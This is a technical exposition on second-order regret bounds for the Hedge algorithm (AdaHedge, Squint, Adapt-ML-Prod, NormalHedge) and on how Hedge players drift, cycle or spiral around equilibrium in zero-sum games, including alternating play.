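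If E is unknown, the learner uses the smallest power of 2 that is at least as large as every range so far. When a round's range exceeds this estimate, the learning rate is too high for the variance bound to apply, but the round still adds at most its range to the regret bound. Since the estimate at least doubles each time, these rounds add at most 4E in total. The regret bound becomes 4√(V_T ln N) + 4E ln N + 6E.

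AdaHedge, the algorithm of de Rooij and colleagues, doesn't estimate the charges from variances. The learner can calculate each charge after the round, so AdaHedge adds them up and sets

η_t = (ln N)/D_{t−1},

where D_t is the total of the charges through round t. This keeps the two parts of the regret in balance. With a rate that never increases, the part other than the charges is at most (ln N)/η_T, which is D_{T−1}, so the regret is at most 2D_T. The square of D_t grows in each round by

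D_t² − D_{t−1}² = 2c_t D_{t−1} + c_t² = 2(ln N) c_t/η_t + c_t².

Since c_t is about (η_t/2) Var_t, the first term on the right is about Var_t ln N, and D_T is about √(V_T ln N). For losses between 0 and 1, the precise result is

R_T ≤ 2√(V_T ln N) + (4/3) ln N + 2.

AdaHedge also plays the same way at any scale. If all losses become ten times as large, so do the charges, and the learning rate falls to a tenth of what it was, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had asked for this stability in the bounds, arguing that a forecaster of temperatures should do equally well in Celsius, Fahrenheit and Kelvin, and AdaHedge has it in the learner's play as well.

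A variance bound covers large losses as well as small ones. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the variance is at most ℓ̄_t(1 − ℓ̄_t), which is small when the learner's expected loss is close to either end. From this, de Rooij and colleagues derive a bound in terms of the best action's total loss L*:

R_T ≤ 2√(L*(T − L*) ln N / T) + (16/3) ln N + 2.

With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and L* = 100, AdaHedge's bound is about 44, and the small-loss bound for a learner that knows L* in advance is 24. If the best action instead loses 9,900, AdaHedge's bound is still about 44, but the small-loss bound rises to 216. This difference matters when someone has converted rewards into losses. The corresponding bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues has larger constants and is about 150 in both cases.

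AdaHedge can still do poorly on easy data because its learning rate never increases. A few difficult early rounds lower the rate. The lower rate spreads out the probabilities, which raises the variance and lowers the rate further. De Rooij and colleagues demonstrate this with two actions over 1,000 rounds. Action 1 loses 1 in each of the first two rounds, then the actions take turns losing 1, starting with action 2. Following the current leader gives a regret of 1/2, but AdaHedge's regret approaches its worst-case bound. Their FlipFlop algorithm alternates between following the leader and using AdaHedge's rate. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of following the leader, plus 4.64, and is also within a constant factor of AdaHedge's guarantee.

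### Squares that belong to one action

The variance under x_t is the same whichever action the learner is compared with. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, consider this a drawback because some actions are harder to compete with than others. The prod algorithm has a bound specific to each action k, based on Σ_t ℓ_t(k)². But prod is not shift-invariant, so the sum grows by 10,000 per round for action 1 in the example. Prod's learning rate is also hard to set because the ideal rate depends on the best action's sum of squares, which can fall when a different action becomes the best. The usual method of restarting whenever a sum doubles works only for sums that never decrease. Researchers called this the problem of impossible tuning.

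Hazan and Kale (2010) add up how far the best action's losses are from their average over time. This sum is zero in the example, since action 1 always loses 100. According to de Rooij and colleagues, Hazan and Kale's bound is always at least as good as the one by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues in terms of L*, up to a constant factor. But to tune the algorithm, the learner must still know the variation in advance or use restarts.

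Gaillard and colleagues instead use the excess losses, the differences between an action's loss and the learner's. The regret that round t adds against action i is r_t(i) = ℓ̄_t − ℓ_t(i), and V_T(i) is the sum of its squares. Their algorithm gives each action its own rate η(i) and weight w(i). After each round it multiplies w(i) by 1 + η(i) r_t(i), and it plays action i with probability proportional to η(i)w(i).

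With these probabilities, the sum of η(i)w(i)r_t(i) over all actions is zero, so the total weight never changes. If the initial weights are 1/N each, no weight can ever exceed 1. The inequality ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z², which holds for z ≥ −1/2, turns this into a bound. For losses between 0 and 1 and rates of at most 1/2, the logarithm of action i's final weight is at least −ln N + η(i)R_T(i) − η(i)²V_T(i), where R_T(i) is the regret against action i. Since this logarithm is at most zero,

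R_T(i) ≤ (ln N)/η(i) + η(i) V_T(i).

Separate rates make the tuning possible because each V_T(i) can only grow. Gaillard and colleagues' adaptive version, Adapt-ML-Prod, lowers each action's rate as that action's sum increases, which adds only a ln ln T dependence to the regret bound. *Impossible Tuning Made Possible* (Chen, Luo and Wei, 2021) later solved the tuning problem for the actions' own squared losses too.

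In the example with losses of 100 and 101, under Hedge's probabilities, V_T(1) levels off at 2.06, less than half the total variance of 5.13. V_T(2) grows by nearly 1 per round, but this does no harm because action 2 is easy to beat. However, Adapt-ML-Prod's action-specific bound has larger constants than AdaHedge's. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it is about 6.5√(1 + V_T(i)) + 20, while AdaHedge's is about 3.0√V_T + 5. The Adapt-ML-Prod bound is therefore smaller only if V_T(i) is less than about a fifth of V_T.

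### Competing with a fraction of the actions

If many actions are good, the learner does not need to find the best one. Regret against the top fraction ε compares the learner with the worst action in that fraction, and ideally the bound contains ln(1/ε) instead of ln N. If the best 10,000 of a million actions are about equally good, this reduces the logarithm from 13.8 to 4.6.

Koolen and van Erven's Squint (2015) achieves such a bound by averaging over learning rates instead of choosing one. As Luo (2026) restates it in *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm*, the learner plays action i with probability proportional to

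∫ exp(η R_{t−1}(i) − η² V_{t−1}(i)) dη, for η from 0 to 1/2.

High rates dominate the integral when an action's lead is large compared with its squared excess losses, and low rates dominate when the lead could be noise. The proof uses the same inequality as for Adapt-ML-Prod. For all ε simultaneously, the regret against the top fraction ε is of order

√(V_T(i_ε) (ln(1/ε) + ln ln T)) + ln(1/ε) + ln ln T,

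where i_ε is the comparison action. The learner does not need to choose ε.

In 2016 Yoav Freund asked whether one algorithm could achieve a bound that holds for every ε and depends on the variance under x_t. Marinov and Zimmert showed in 2021 that this is impossible in general. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, avoid this impossibility by averaging the squares differently. Their algorithm modifies NormalHedge, an older rule without a fixed learning rate. It assigns each action a potential t^(−1/2) exp(R²/2t), where R is the regret against that action, or zero if the regret is negative. Here t is an internal clock that advances just enough to keep the total potential constant.

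The learner plays each action in proportion to the slope of its potential, but the bound weights the squared excess losses by the curvature. For Hedge's exponential potential, slope and curvature are proportional, so weighting by curvature is the same as weighting by the learner's probabilities. In NormalHedge, an action with negative regret has zero slope but positive curvature, so it adds to the bound even though the learner doesn't play it. If one action never loses and all the others always lose 1, the curvature-weighted sum keeps growing after the learner has settled on the good action. Freund and colleagues give a refined measure that stops growing in this case.

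The theorem published by Freund and colleagues is of limited use in short games because its running total of variance starts at 512e²B² ln N, where B is the range of the losses. With ten actions and a range of 1, the regret bound against the best action is about 345 before any variance accumulates. Ordinary Hedge guarantees regret of at most 107 over 10,000 rounds. Freund and colleagues have since announced a bound of order √((V + ln N) ln(1/ε)), where V is the curvature-weighted sum, and a lower bound that matches it up to a constant. Luo gets a similar result by giving all actions in Squint a shared, curvature-weighted sum. His bound avoids the large starting value but keeps the ln ln T term.

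| Rule | Squares in the main term | Needed in advance | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge with variance-based rate | Variance under x_t | Nothing | Ignores the common part |
| Hazan and Kale's rule | Best action's deviations from its average over time | Their sum, or restarts | A steady best action adds nothing |
| AdaHedge | Variance under x_t | Nothing | Same play at every scale, smaller constants |
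| Adapt-ML-Prod | Excess losses of the comparison action | Range of the losses | A separate bound for each action |
| Squint | Excess losses of the comparison action | Range of the losses | ln(1/ε) instead of ln N |
| Modified NormalHedge | Excess losses of all actions, weighted by curvature | Range of the losses | ln(1/ε) with one shared sum |

### When the losses are random

Random losses are a natural test of whether these refinements are worth the trouble. Suppose that the loss vectors are independent draws from one distribution on values between 0 and 1, and that the best action's expected loss is lower than any other's by at least a gap Δ. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, show that Hedge with the ordinary decreasing rate η_t = 2√(ln N / t) already does well here. For three or more actions, its expected regret against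 the best action is at most

(4 ln N + 25)/Δ

for any number of rounds. No algorithm can improve on the order (ln N)/Δ.

The proof divides the game into two phases. In the first, which lasts about (ln N)/Δ² rounds, noise can hide the best action, but the worst-case bound limits the regret to order (ln N)/Δ. After that, the best action's lead grows in proportion to t while the learning rate shrinks only like 1/√t, so the other actions' weights vanish quickly enough to keep the remaining regret bounded.

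A constant rate tuned to T does not have this property. Even if one action never loses and all the others always lose 1, Hedge's regret with this rate is of order √(T ln N), because the rate is too low from the start. Restarting Hedge in periods of doubling length has the same problem. Mourtada and Gaïffas therefore recommend the decreasing rate even when the learner knows T.

They also ran simulations with ten actions and Δ = 0.1, in which the actions lost 1 with probability 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Over 50 trials, the average regret of decreasing Hedge leveled off close to that of AdaHedge, while the constant-rate and restarting versions did worse. The bound for this case is 342, which is smaller than the worst-case bound of √(T ln N) only after about 51,000 rounds. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what happens in shorter games.

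Second-order methods have an advantage when the gap is small but the losses of good actions move together. The Bernstein condition, in its strongest form, expresses this as

E[(ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(i*))²] ≤ B · E[ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(i*)]

for every action i, where i* is the best action and B is a constant. Under this condition, the expected value of V_T(i*) is at most B times the expected regret R. A bound of the form R ≤ C√(V_T(i*) ln N) then gives R ≤ C√(B R ln N), so R is at most C²B ln N, regardless of T and Δ. Adapt-ML-Prod and Squint have bounds of this type, apart from smaller terms. For decreasing Hedge, Mourtada and Gaïffas construct losses with B = 1 for which the regret is of order √(T ln N).

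In a simple example, one of ten actions never loses and the other nine lose 0.01 in every round. After 10,000 rounds, decreasing Hedge has a regret of about 54, because its learning rate is set for losses that range from 0 to 1. AdaHedge adjusts to the actual scale after the first round, and its regret is about 0.015.

Decreasing Hedge and algorithms with second-order bounds are equally robust to tampering. In *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, Ito (2021) lets an adversary alter the random losses by a total of at most C. Both kinds of algorithm then have regret of order (ln N)/Δ + √(C ln N / Δ), and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order.

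### Rare, very large losses

Most range-adaptive bounds have a term for the largest loss, and authors usually call this term lower-order. In the bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, it comes from rounds when the range jumps and the learning rate is suddenly too high. Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025) show in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* that this term can exceed all the others if the losses are heavy-tailed. They assume only that each action's average squared loss is at most θ, with no limit on any single loss.

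Moulin and colleagues base their argument on a distribution in which each of the N·T losses equals √(NT) with probability 1/(NT) and is otherwise zero. The average squared loss is then 1, but the expected size of the largest loss is at least half of √(NT). With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the expected largest loss is about 2,000, while √(θT ln N), the term that is supposed to dominate, is only 263. This shows that the guarantees are weak, but the algorithms' actual regret may be lower. Moulin and colleagues doubt that a better analysis could give the existing algorithms strong enough guarantees, but they only sketch an argument for this.

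An earlier remedy shrinks all the losses in a round so that none exceeds the previous maximum. The total amount removed this way can be as large as the largest loss, so the problematic term returns. Moulin and colleagues instead give each action its own rate η_t(i), which falls as either the total variance or that action's squared excess losses accumulate. If |r_t(i)| is greater than 1/η_t(i), the algorithm treats it as zero, so it ignores an action's result when that result is far out of line with what came before. Discarding it costs at most

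|r_t(i)| ≤ η_t(i) r_t(i)²,

because η_t(i)|r_t(i)| is above 1 whenever the rule applies. The discarded amounts therefore fit into the second-order term, and the bound needs no separate term for the largest loss. For any sequence of losses, the regret against the best action i* is of order

√((V_T + V_T(i*)) ln(NT)).

For heavy-tailed losses, this gives a regret bound of √(θT ln(NT)) without requiring knowledge of θ or the range of the losses. A second algorithm reduces the logarithm to ln N, but only the first achieves a bound of θ ln(NT)/Δ when there is a gap Δ. Moulin and colleagues leave open whether its ln T factor is necessary. AdaHedge provably plays the same way when the losses are rescaled, but this has not been proved for either of these algorithms.

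## Two Hedge players in a zero-sum game

Hedge's regret bound holds against any opponent, including another player who runs Hedge. If both players of a zero-sum game use it, their average strategies therefore approach equilibrium. But the strategies they play in each round often drift away from equilibrium, and the second-order part of the regret gives the exact rate of this drift.

### What the worst-case bound gives

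Let A again be the matrix of player 1's losses, with entries between 0 and 1. Player 2's losses are the entries of −A, which have the same range. With η = √(8 ln N / T), each player's average regret is at most √(ln N / (2T)). The duality gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two average regrets, so it is at most

√(2 ln N / T).

With ten actions each, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 46,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.02. Player 1's average loss is then within 0.005 of the game's value v, the loss that player 1 can guarantee not to exceed and that player 2 can force on it. An equilibrium strategy would have kept player 1's average loss at or below v, so its actual average is above v by at most its average regret. By the same argument for player 2, player 1's average loss is below v by at most player 2's average regret.

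Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, prove the min-max theorem with only one Hedge player. Player 2 sees x_t and chooses the reply y_t that maximizes player 1's loss. A player who always gives the best reply never has positive regret, so the duality gap is at most player 1's average regret, which goes to zero as T grows. Their later article *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* analyzes the algorithm using KL divergence, which is also the right tool for following the players' actual strategies.

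The proof also gives a method for solving games. By the bound √(ln N / (2T)), about 11,500 rounds are enough to reach a target of 0.01 with ten actions, a quarter of what two Hedge players need. Player 2's best reply can always be a single action, so its average strategy uses at most T actions, which helps when Player 2 has a huge number of actions.

### The outward drift

Now suppose both players run Hedge and choose simultaneously, and the game has an equilibrium (x*, y*) in which both players use every action with positive probability. All of player 1's actions must then have the same expected loss v against y*, since otherwise player 1 would drop the worse ones. Likewise, every action of player 2 gives player 1 expected loss v when player 1 plays x*.

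The regret identity for Hedge, applied to a single round and to the fixed strategies x* and y*, gives

⟨x_t, Ay_t⟩ − ⟨x*, Ay_t⟩ = [KL(x*, x_t) − KL(x*, x_{t+1})]/η + c_t,

⟨x_t, Ay*⟩ − ⟨x_t, Ay_t⟩ = [KL(y*, y_t) − KL(y*, y_{t+1})]/η + d_t,

where c_t and d_t are the two players' charges. On the left, ⟨x*, Ay_t⟩ and ⟨x_t, Ay*⟩ both equal v. When we add the two lines, everything on the left cancels. Writing D_t for the summed divergence KL(x*, x_t) + KL(y*, y_t), we get

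D_{t+1} − D_t = η(c_t + d_t).

This is exact for any learning rate. A charge is never negative, so the divergence from equilibrium never falls. It stays the same only if all of each player's actions have equal losses, which means that the players are already at an equilibrium. For a small learning rate, each charge is about η/2 times the variance, so

D_{t+1} − D_t ≈ (η²/2) × (the variance of player 1's losses + the variance of player 2's losses).

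For a single learner, the second-order term adds to the regret. When two learners play a zero-sum game, one player's gain relative to its equilibrium strategy is the other's loss, and their second-order terms can only appear as distance from equilibrium.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 loses 1 if the coins match, and player 2 loses 1 if they differ. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss makes the game zero-sum and doesn't change the probabilities Hedge assigns. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

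Let η = 0.1, and let player 1 start at (0.6, 0.4) and player 2 at (0.5, 0.5). Player 1's two actions both have an expected loss of 0.5, so it doesn't move. Player 2's expected loss is 0.4 for heads and 0.6 for tails, with a variance of 0.01. It moves to about (0.505, 0.495), and the summed divergence rises from 0.02041 to 0.02046. This increase of 0.00005 matches the formula's prediction of (0.1²/2) × 0.01.

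If both players had started at (0.5, 0.5), as in standard Hedge, all their losses would have been equal and neither would ever have moved. This is because the equilibrium of matching pennies is uniform. In a game with unequal stakes, the uniform start is generally not an equilibrium, so the drift begins in the first round.

### A spiral around the equilibrium

To see where the drift leads, let p be the logarithm of player 1's odds of showing heads, ln(x_t(1)/x_t(2)), and q the same quantity for player 2. Both are zero at equilibrium. Close to it, one round of Hedge changes them by

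p → p − (η/2) q,  q → q + (η/2) p.

Player 2 wants to match, so it shifts toward the action player 1 favors, while player 1 wants to differ and shifts away from the action player 2 favors. The resulting step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point (p, q). Because the step is straight, it ends slightly outside the circle on which it began, and p² + q² grows by a factor of 1 + η²/4.

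With η = 0.1, that factor is 1.0025. The players circle the equilibrium once in about 126 rounds, and each loop leaves them about 17% farther from it. After 1,000 rounds, their probabilities of showing heads swing between roughly 0.2 and 0.8, and the duality gap of their current strategies has risen from 0.1 at the start to between 0.3 and 0.4.

The duality gap of the average strategies after the same 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.011. The two facts fit together because Hedge's current probabilities record total losses. For any two actions i and j of player 1,

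ln(x_{T+1}(i)/x_{T+1}(j)) = ln(x_1(i)/x_1(j)) − ηT[(Aȳ)(i) − (Aȳ)(j)].

The bracket compares the two actions against player 2's average strategy ȳ, and it is zero for every pair of actions when ȳ is an equilibrium strategy that makes player 1 indifferent. It equals minus the change in the log-odds, divided by ηT. The players can therefore keep moving outward forever while their averages converge, as long as the log-odds grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

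Someone who wants to compute an equilibrium can use the players' average strategies and ignore the path, but those averages can be a poor guide to play at any particular time. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) gives the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average over time but swing from one extreme to the other.

### Continuous time

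The players move away from the equilibrium only because they update in discrete steps. If both adjusted their probabilities continuously, the second-order terms would vanish and D would stay constant. In matching pennies, the players would then follow a closed loop around the equilibrium forever. With η = 0.1, each loop near the equilibrium would take as long as about 126 discrete rounds.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that in larger zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between total payoffs. A player's losses depend only on the opponent's strategy, so a set of starting points, measured by these differences, keeps its volume as it moves. The differences also stay bounded because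 D is constant. By a theorem of Poincaré (1890), a bounded motion that preserves volume must keep returning close to where it started.

In continuous time, Hedge's total regret is at most (ln N)/η whatever the opponent does, so the average regret shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. Even so, the strategies never converge. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that fast regret minimization does not imply convergence to equilibrium, and that one can't tell from regret alone whether a system converges or cycles.

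If no equilibrium uses every action, the terms that canceled before add up to zero or less, because x* still limits player 1's loss to v and may make it smaller when player 2 plays a poor action. This pulls the players inward. In continuous time, they gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then circle among the rest. They converge to a Nash equilibrium only if the game has a single equilibrium, in which each player uses only one action.

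### A best-responding opponent

An inward pull can also come from the opponent's rule. Guo, Mu and Yang (2024), in *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm*, study the pairing from Freund and Schapire's proof, in which player 2 sees x_t and gives the best reply. For player 1 alone, the change in divergence is

KL(x*, x_{t+1}) − KL(x*, x_t) = η(v − ⟨x_t, Ay_t⟩) + ηc_t.

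A best reply makes player 1 lose at least v, so the first term on the right is never positive. For losses between 0 and 1, the second-order term is at most η/8. The divergence therefore decreases whenever player 1's loss exceeds v by more than η/8. It can increase only when the loss is within η/8 of v, which means that player 1's strategy is already nearly optimal.

In the matching pennies example, player 1 starts with log-odds of 0.405. Player 2 replies with heads, and the log-odds fall by 0.1 per round to 0.305, 0.205, 0.105, 0.005 and −0.095. Tails is then the best reply, which brings the log-odds back to 0.005. After that, they alternate between 0.005 and −0.095. Player 2 alternates between heads and tails, so its average over the cycle is exactly its equilibrium strategy.

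Guo and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the entries of A are rational, the game has a unique equilibrium that uses every action, η is small enough and A satisfies a further technical condition. Play eventually becomes periodic, and player 2's average over one period is an exact equilibrium strategy. The outward drift therefore depends on both players' learning rules, not on Hedge alone. However, the result requires player 2 to know x_t before it moves.

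### Drift to the boundary

When both players run Hedge simultaneously, nothing offsets the second-order terms. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) shows that if an equilibrium uses every action, play moves away from it and toward the boundary, the set of strategy pairs in which at least one action has probability zero. Hedge never reaches the boundary, because its probabilities are always positive, but in the long run some action always has a probability close to zero, though not necessarily the same action every time. In matching pennies, a player's probability of heads can go from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and back as play moves from one corner to the next.

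If no equilibrium uses every action, Bailey and Piliouras find that the players first drop the actions that appear in no equilibrium, as in continuous time. Their strategies then drift outward again among the remaining actions. The results also cover players with different learning rates, networks of players in which each connected pair plays a zero-sum game, and related rules such as gradient descent. For different learning rates, dividing each player's divergence in the calculation above by that player's η makes the first-order parts cancel as before.

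Yun Kuen Cheung independently proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that Hedge converges to the boundary for any constant learning rate. Discrete Hedge approximates its continuous version well over a few rounds, but the errors all point outward, so they accumulate instead of canceling. Discrete Hedge therefore lacks the recurrence of the continuous version, which some researchers had expected it to share.

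Lowering the learning rate during the game slows the drift but may not stop it. D increases in proportion to η_t² times the variances, and for a rate of order 1/√t, the sum of the η_t² grows without limit, like ln T. Bailey and Piliouras's result covers some decreasing rates. Cheung and Piliouras show that if η_t is a large enough multiple of 1/√t, every region contains starting points from which play eventually comes close to the boundary.

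The players can't rely on starting at the equilibrium either, if they see only each other's sampled actions. In matching pennies with η = 0.1, suppose both start at (0.5, 0.5) and each updates on the side the other showed. Each player's loss vector is then (1, 0) or (0, 1), with a variance of 1/4. The first round raises D from zero to 0.0025, fifty times the increase in the earlier example. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that play under this kind of sampling converges to the boundary in every nontrivial two-player zero-sum game.

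Other well-known learning rules also drift away from equilibrium, but the drift is unusually easy to calculate for plain Hedge. A small change to the rule can reverse the drift. The modified rule, Optimistic Hedge, converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, though not always quickly, according to the survey of earlier work in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026).

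### Chaos in the total payoffs

Cheung and Piliouras ask whether an observer who knows the starting point approximately could predict the players' later strategies. They take a small region of starting points, described by the players' total payoffs for each action, and follow its volume. Continuous play preserves this volume. One round of discrete Hedge multiplies the volume around a point by

1 + Cη² + terms of order η⁴.

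For a zero-sum game, C is the variance of A(i, j) − (Ay)(i) − (Aᵀx)(j) when the players draw i and j independently from x and y. It measures how much the outcome depends on the combination of the two actions, beyond what each action contributes separately. If both players use all their actions, C is positive unless A(i, j) has the form a_i − b_j. In a game of that form, C is zero and each player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does.

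In matching pennies, C equals 4x(1)x(2)y(1)y(2), which is 1/4 at the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the volume of a small region near the equilibrium grows by 0.25% per round and doubles in about 280 rounds. If all probabilities stay above some fixed level, the volume grows exponentially. The distance between two nearby starting points can then double in a number of rounds of order 1/η². Cheung and Piliouras call this Lyapunov chaos, after a standard measure of how fast small differences grow.

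Exponential growth gives another proof that play must approach the boundary. A total payoff changes by a limited amount in each round, so after t rounds the region fits into a box whose volume is at most a polynomial in t. If the region stayed away from the boundary forever, its volume would grow exponentially and eventually exceed that of the box. So at least one starting point in the region must lead close to the boundary. This argument works whether or not an equilibrium uses every action, but its conclusion is weaker than Bailey and Piliouras's theorem, which applies to every starting point other than an equilibrium.

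"Chaos" usually describes a system that stays in a bounded region and mixes nearby points in a complicated way. Here, however, the total payoffs can grow without limit, and near the equilibrium of matching pennies, two nearby points move apart only because both are spiraling away from the center. The growth also slows near the boundary, where C is close to zero. The follow-up *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) contains stronger results on how far play strays from equilibrium in almost all zero-sum games, although its main theorem on this does not cover ordinary rock, paper, scissors.

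Both papers conclude that if human players in zero-sum games do settle at equilibrium, as some economists believe, they can't be following simple rules like Hedge. That inference holds for the rules and conditions in the theorems, but people may also change their learning rates, respond in turn, or recognize a cycle and exploit it.

### Why the drift costs √T

Two Hedge players don't have much less regret than the worst-case bound allows, even though each faces an opponent whose strategy changes gradually. Matching pennies shows why. An approximate calculation for small η and large T gives the size of their regret.

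Far from the equilibrium, both players are nearly certain of their actions most of the time, so the variances are close to zero. The divergence D grows almost entirely while one player switches from one action to the other and its opponent stays put. During a switch, the losses of the switching player's two actions differ by nearly 1, so its log-odds change by about η per round. Adding up (η²/2)x_t(1)x_t(2) over the switch gives η/2. A full cycle has four switches, two by each player, so it adds 2η to D.

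The cycles get longer as the players move outward. If the divergence is D, each player's log-odds swing between about −2D and 2D, which takes 8D/η rounds for a full cycle. Dividing 2η by this number gives an average increase of η²/(4D) per round, so D² grows by about η²/2 per round and

D_T ≈ η√(T/2).

The sum of the two players' regrets is about D_T/η, because the log-odds are η times the differences in total losses. Hence

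R_T^1 + R_T^2 ≈ √(T/2).

The learning rate cancels out because a higher rate drives the players farther out but also brings them back faster. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the sum of the regrets is roughly 70. The worst-case bound for two players with the best η is 118, so playing against another Hedge learner instead of an adversary reduces the sum by less than half.

For a fixed learning rate, the worst-case bound contains the term ηT/8, which grows linearly in T, but in matching pennies the regret grows only like √T. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves the same effect for gradient descent, whose average regret goes to zero with a fixed step size in zero-sum games with two actions per player.

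### No learning rate avoids it

Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, prove that plain Hedge cannot guarantee regret of lower order than √T in self-play, a question that Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire had left open. In their theorem, two players with two actions each start with probabilities (0.4, 0.6). For any large enough T and any learning rate, there is a game in which at least one player has regret of order √T or more at some round between T and T + √T. Because the game depends on the learning rate, the theorem excludes a single rate that works well for all games, but not one that works well for a particular game.

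The proof uses three games, one for each range of η, with losses between −1 and 1. In all three, player 1 loses 1 if the two players choose the same action and gains 1 if they choose different ones. Only player 2's losses differ between the games.

When the learning rate η is at most a constant times 1/√T, player 1's regret is at least of order √T. Player 2's two actions always have equal losses, so it never moves from (0.4, 0.6). Player 1 therefore faces the same losses in every round, −0.2 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2. It needs about 1/η rounds to raise the probability of action 1 from 0.4 to 1/2, and until then it loses at least 0.2 more per round than action 1 would, so its regret is at least of order 1/η. Since player 2 never moves, this regret comes entirely from player 1 learning too slowly, which the (ln N)/η term of the regret bound accounts for.

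**High rates, from 3 upward.** Both players now have the same losses, so they would both do well if one settled on action 1 and the other on action 2. But they start from the same strategy and see the same losses, so their strategies always match. With η = 3, their probability of action 1 goes from 0.4 to 0.69, 0.19, 0.91 and 0.07, then keeps jumping between about 0.93 and 0.07, because each player reacts to the other's strategy from the previous round. Their expected loss is (2x_t(1) − 1)², which is at least 0.04 in every round and settles at about 0.74. The total losses of the two fixed actions add up to zero, so the better action's total is never above zero. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

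**Rates in between.** Here the game is matching pennies, and the outward drift does the damage. Chen and Peng first show that D increases in each round by at least

e^(−7) η² [x_t(1)x_t(2)(2y_t(1) − 1)² + y_t(1)y_t(2)(2x_t(1) − 1)²].

Apart from the constant, this is η² times the sum of the two variances. The constant e^(−7), about 0.0009, is much smaller than the 2 given by the approximation for small η, because the inequality has to hold for all η up to 3. They then follow the switches from side to side to prove that D reaches at least c√T η after T rounds, for some small constant c.

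At that point, at least one player is almost certain of its action. Its log-odds are of order √T η and change by at most 2η per round, so its probabilities can't return to near even for order √T rounds. This gives the other player time to switch to the action that wins against it and stay there. For order √T rounds, one player then loses at least 1/4 per round while the other gains the same amount. Each player's total loss changes by order √T over this stretch, so it must be at least that far from zero either before or after. At that time, one of the players has a positive total loss of order √T. The better fixed action never has a positive total loss, so that player's regret is at least as large.

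Of the three games, only matching pennies is zero-sum. The case for low learning rates would also work in a zero-sum game, for example if player 2's actions were identical and one of player 1's actions were always better than the other. Overshooting at high learning rates depends on the players' shared interests, and Chen and Peng do not show that regret of order T can occur in zero-sum self-play.

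The constants in these bounds are too small to predict regret in games of realistic length. The induction behind the bound on D uses a factor of 10^(−10), while the approximate calculation for matching pennies gives a factor of about 1.4 with losses between −1 and 1. The theorem is useful because it shows that no learning rate achieves a better order.

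## Two players who move in turn

Two Hedge players who update simultaneously drift away from equilibrium, because each responds to a strategy that the other is about to leave. In alternating play, player 1 updates against y_t, and player 2 then updates against the new strategy x_{t+1} instead of the old x_t. The update formula stays the same. Programs that solve large games such as poker routinely use alternation because it works well in practice.

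In matching pennies, let p and q again be the two players' log-odds of showing heads. Near the equilibrium, one round of alternating play changes them by

p → p − (η/2) q, then q → q + (η/2) p, using the new p.

These two steps leave p² + q² − (η/2)pq exactly unchanged, so in this approximation the players go around a fixed ellipse instead of spiraling outward.

### Scoring each loss vector twice

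Alternating play produces the strategy pairs (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_1), (x_2, y_2), (x_3, y_2) and so on. Each y_t meets player 1's strategy before the update and again after it. Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, therefore score each loss vector against both strategies. This is the alternating regret:

R_T^alt = Σ_t (⟨x_t, ℓ_t⟩ + ⟨x_{t+1}, ℓ_t⟩) − 2 min_i Σ_t ℓ_t(i).

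They divide it by two, but most later work uses the form above.

For player 1 the loss vector is A y_t. For player 2 it is −Aᵀx_{t+1}, scored at y_t and y_{t+1}. When one adds the two players' alternating regrets in a zero-sum game, the losses they actually incurred cancel, except at the very beginning and end. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the duality gap of the average strategies is therefore at most

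(the sum of the two alternating regrets + 1) / (2T).

Player 1's average here runs from x_2 to x_{T+1}, the strategies that player 2 responded to.

### Why the second-order terms cancel

Scored before its update, Hedge pays c_t more in round t than a learner who updates continuously during the round. This charge equals KL(x_t, x_{t+1})/η. Scored after its update, Hedge pays less than the continuous learner, and the saving is b_t = KL(x_{t+1}, x_t)/η. Hait, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, derive both facts from the update formula. In the one-round regret identity, scoring x_{t+1} instead of x_t only replaces c_t with −b_t:

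⟨x_{t+1}, ℓ_t⟩ − ℓ_t(i) = [KL(i, x_t) − KL(i, x_{t+1})]/η − b_t.

The charge c_t is about (η/2) Var_t. The whole update lowers the learner's expected loss on ℓ_t by about η Var_t, so the saving b_t is also about (η/2) Var_t. The charge and the saving cancel when we add the scores before and after the update.

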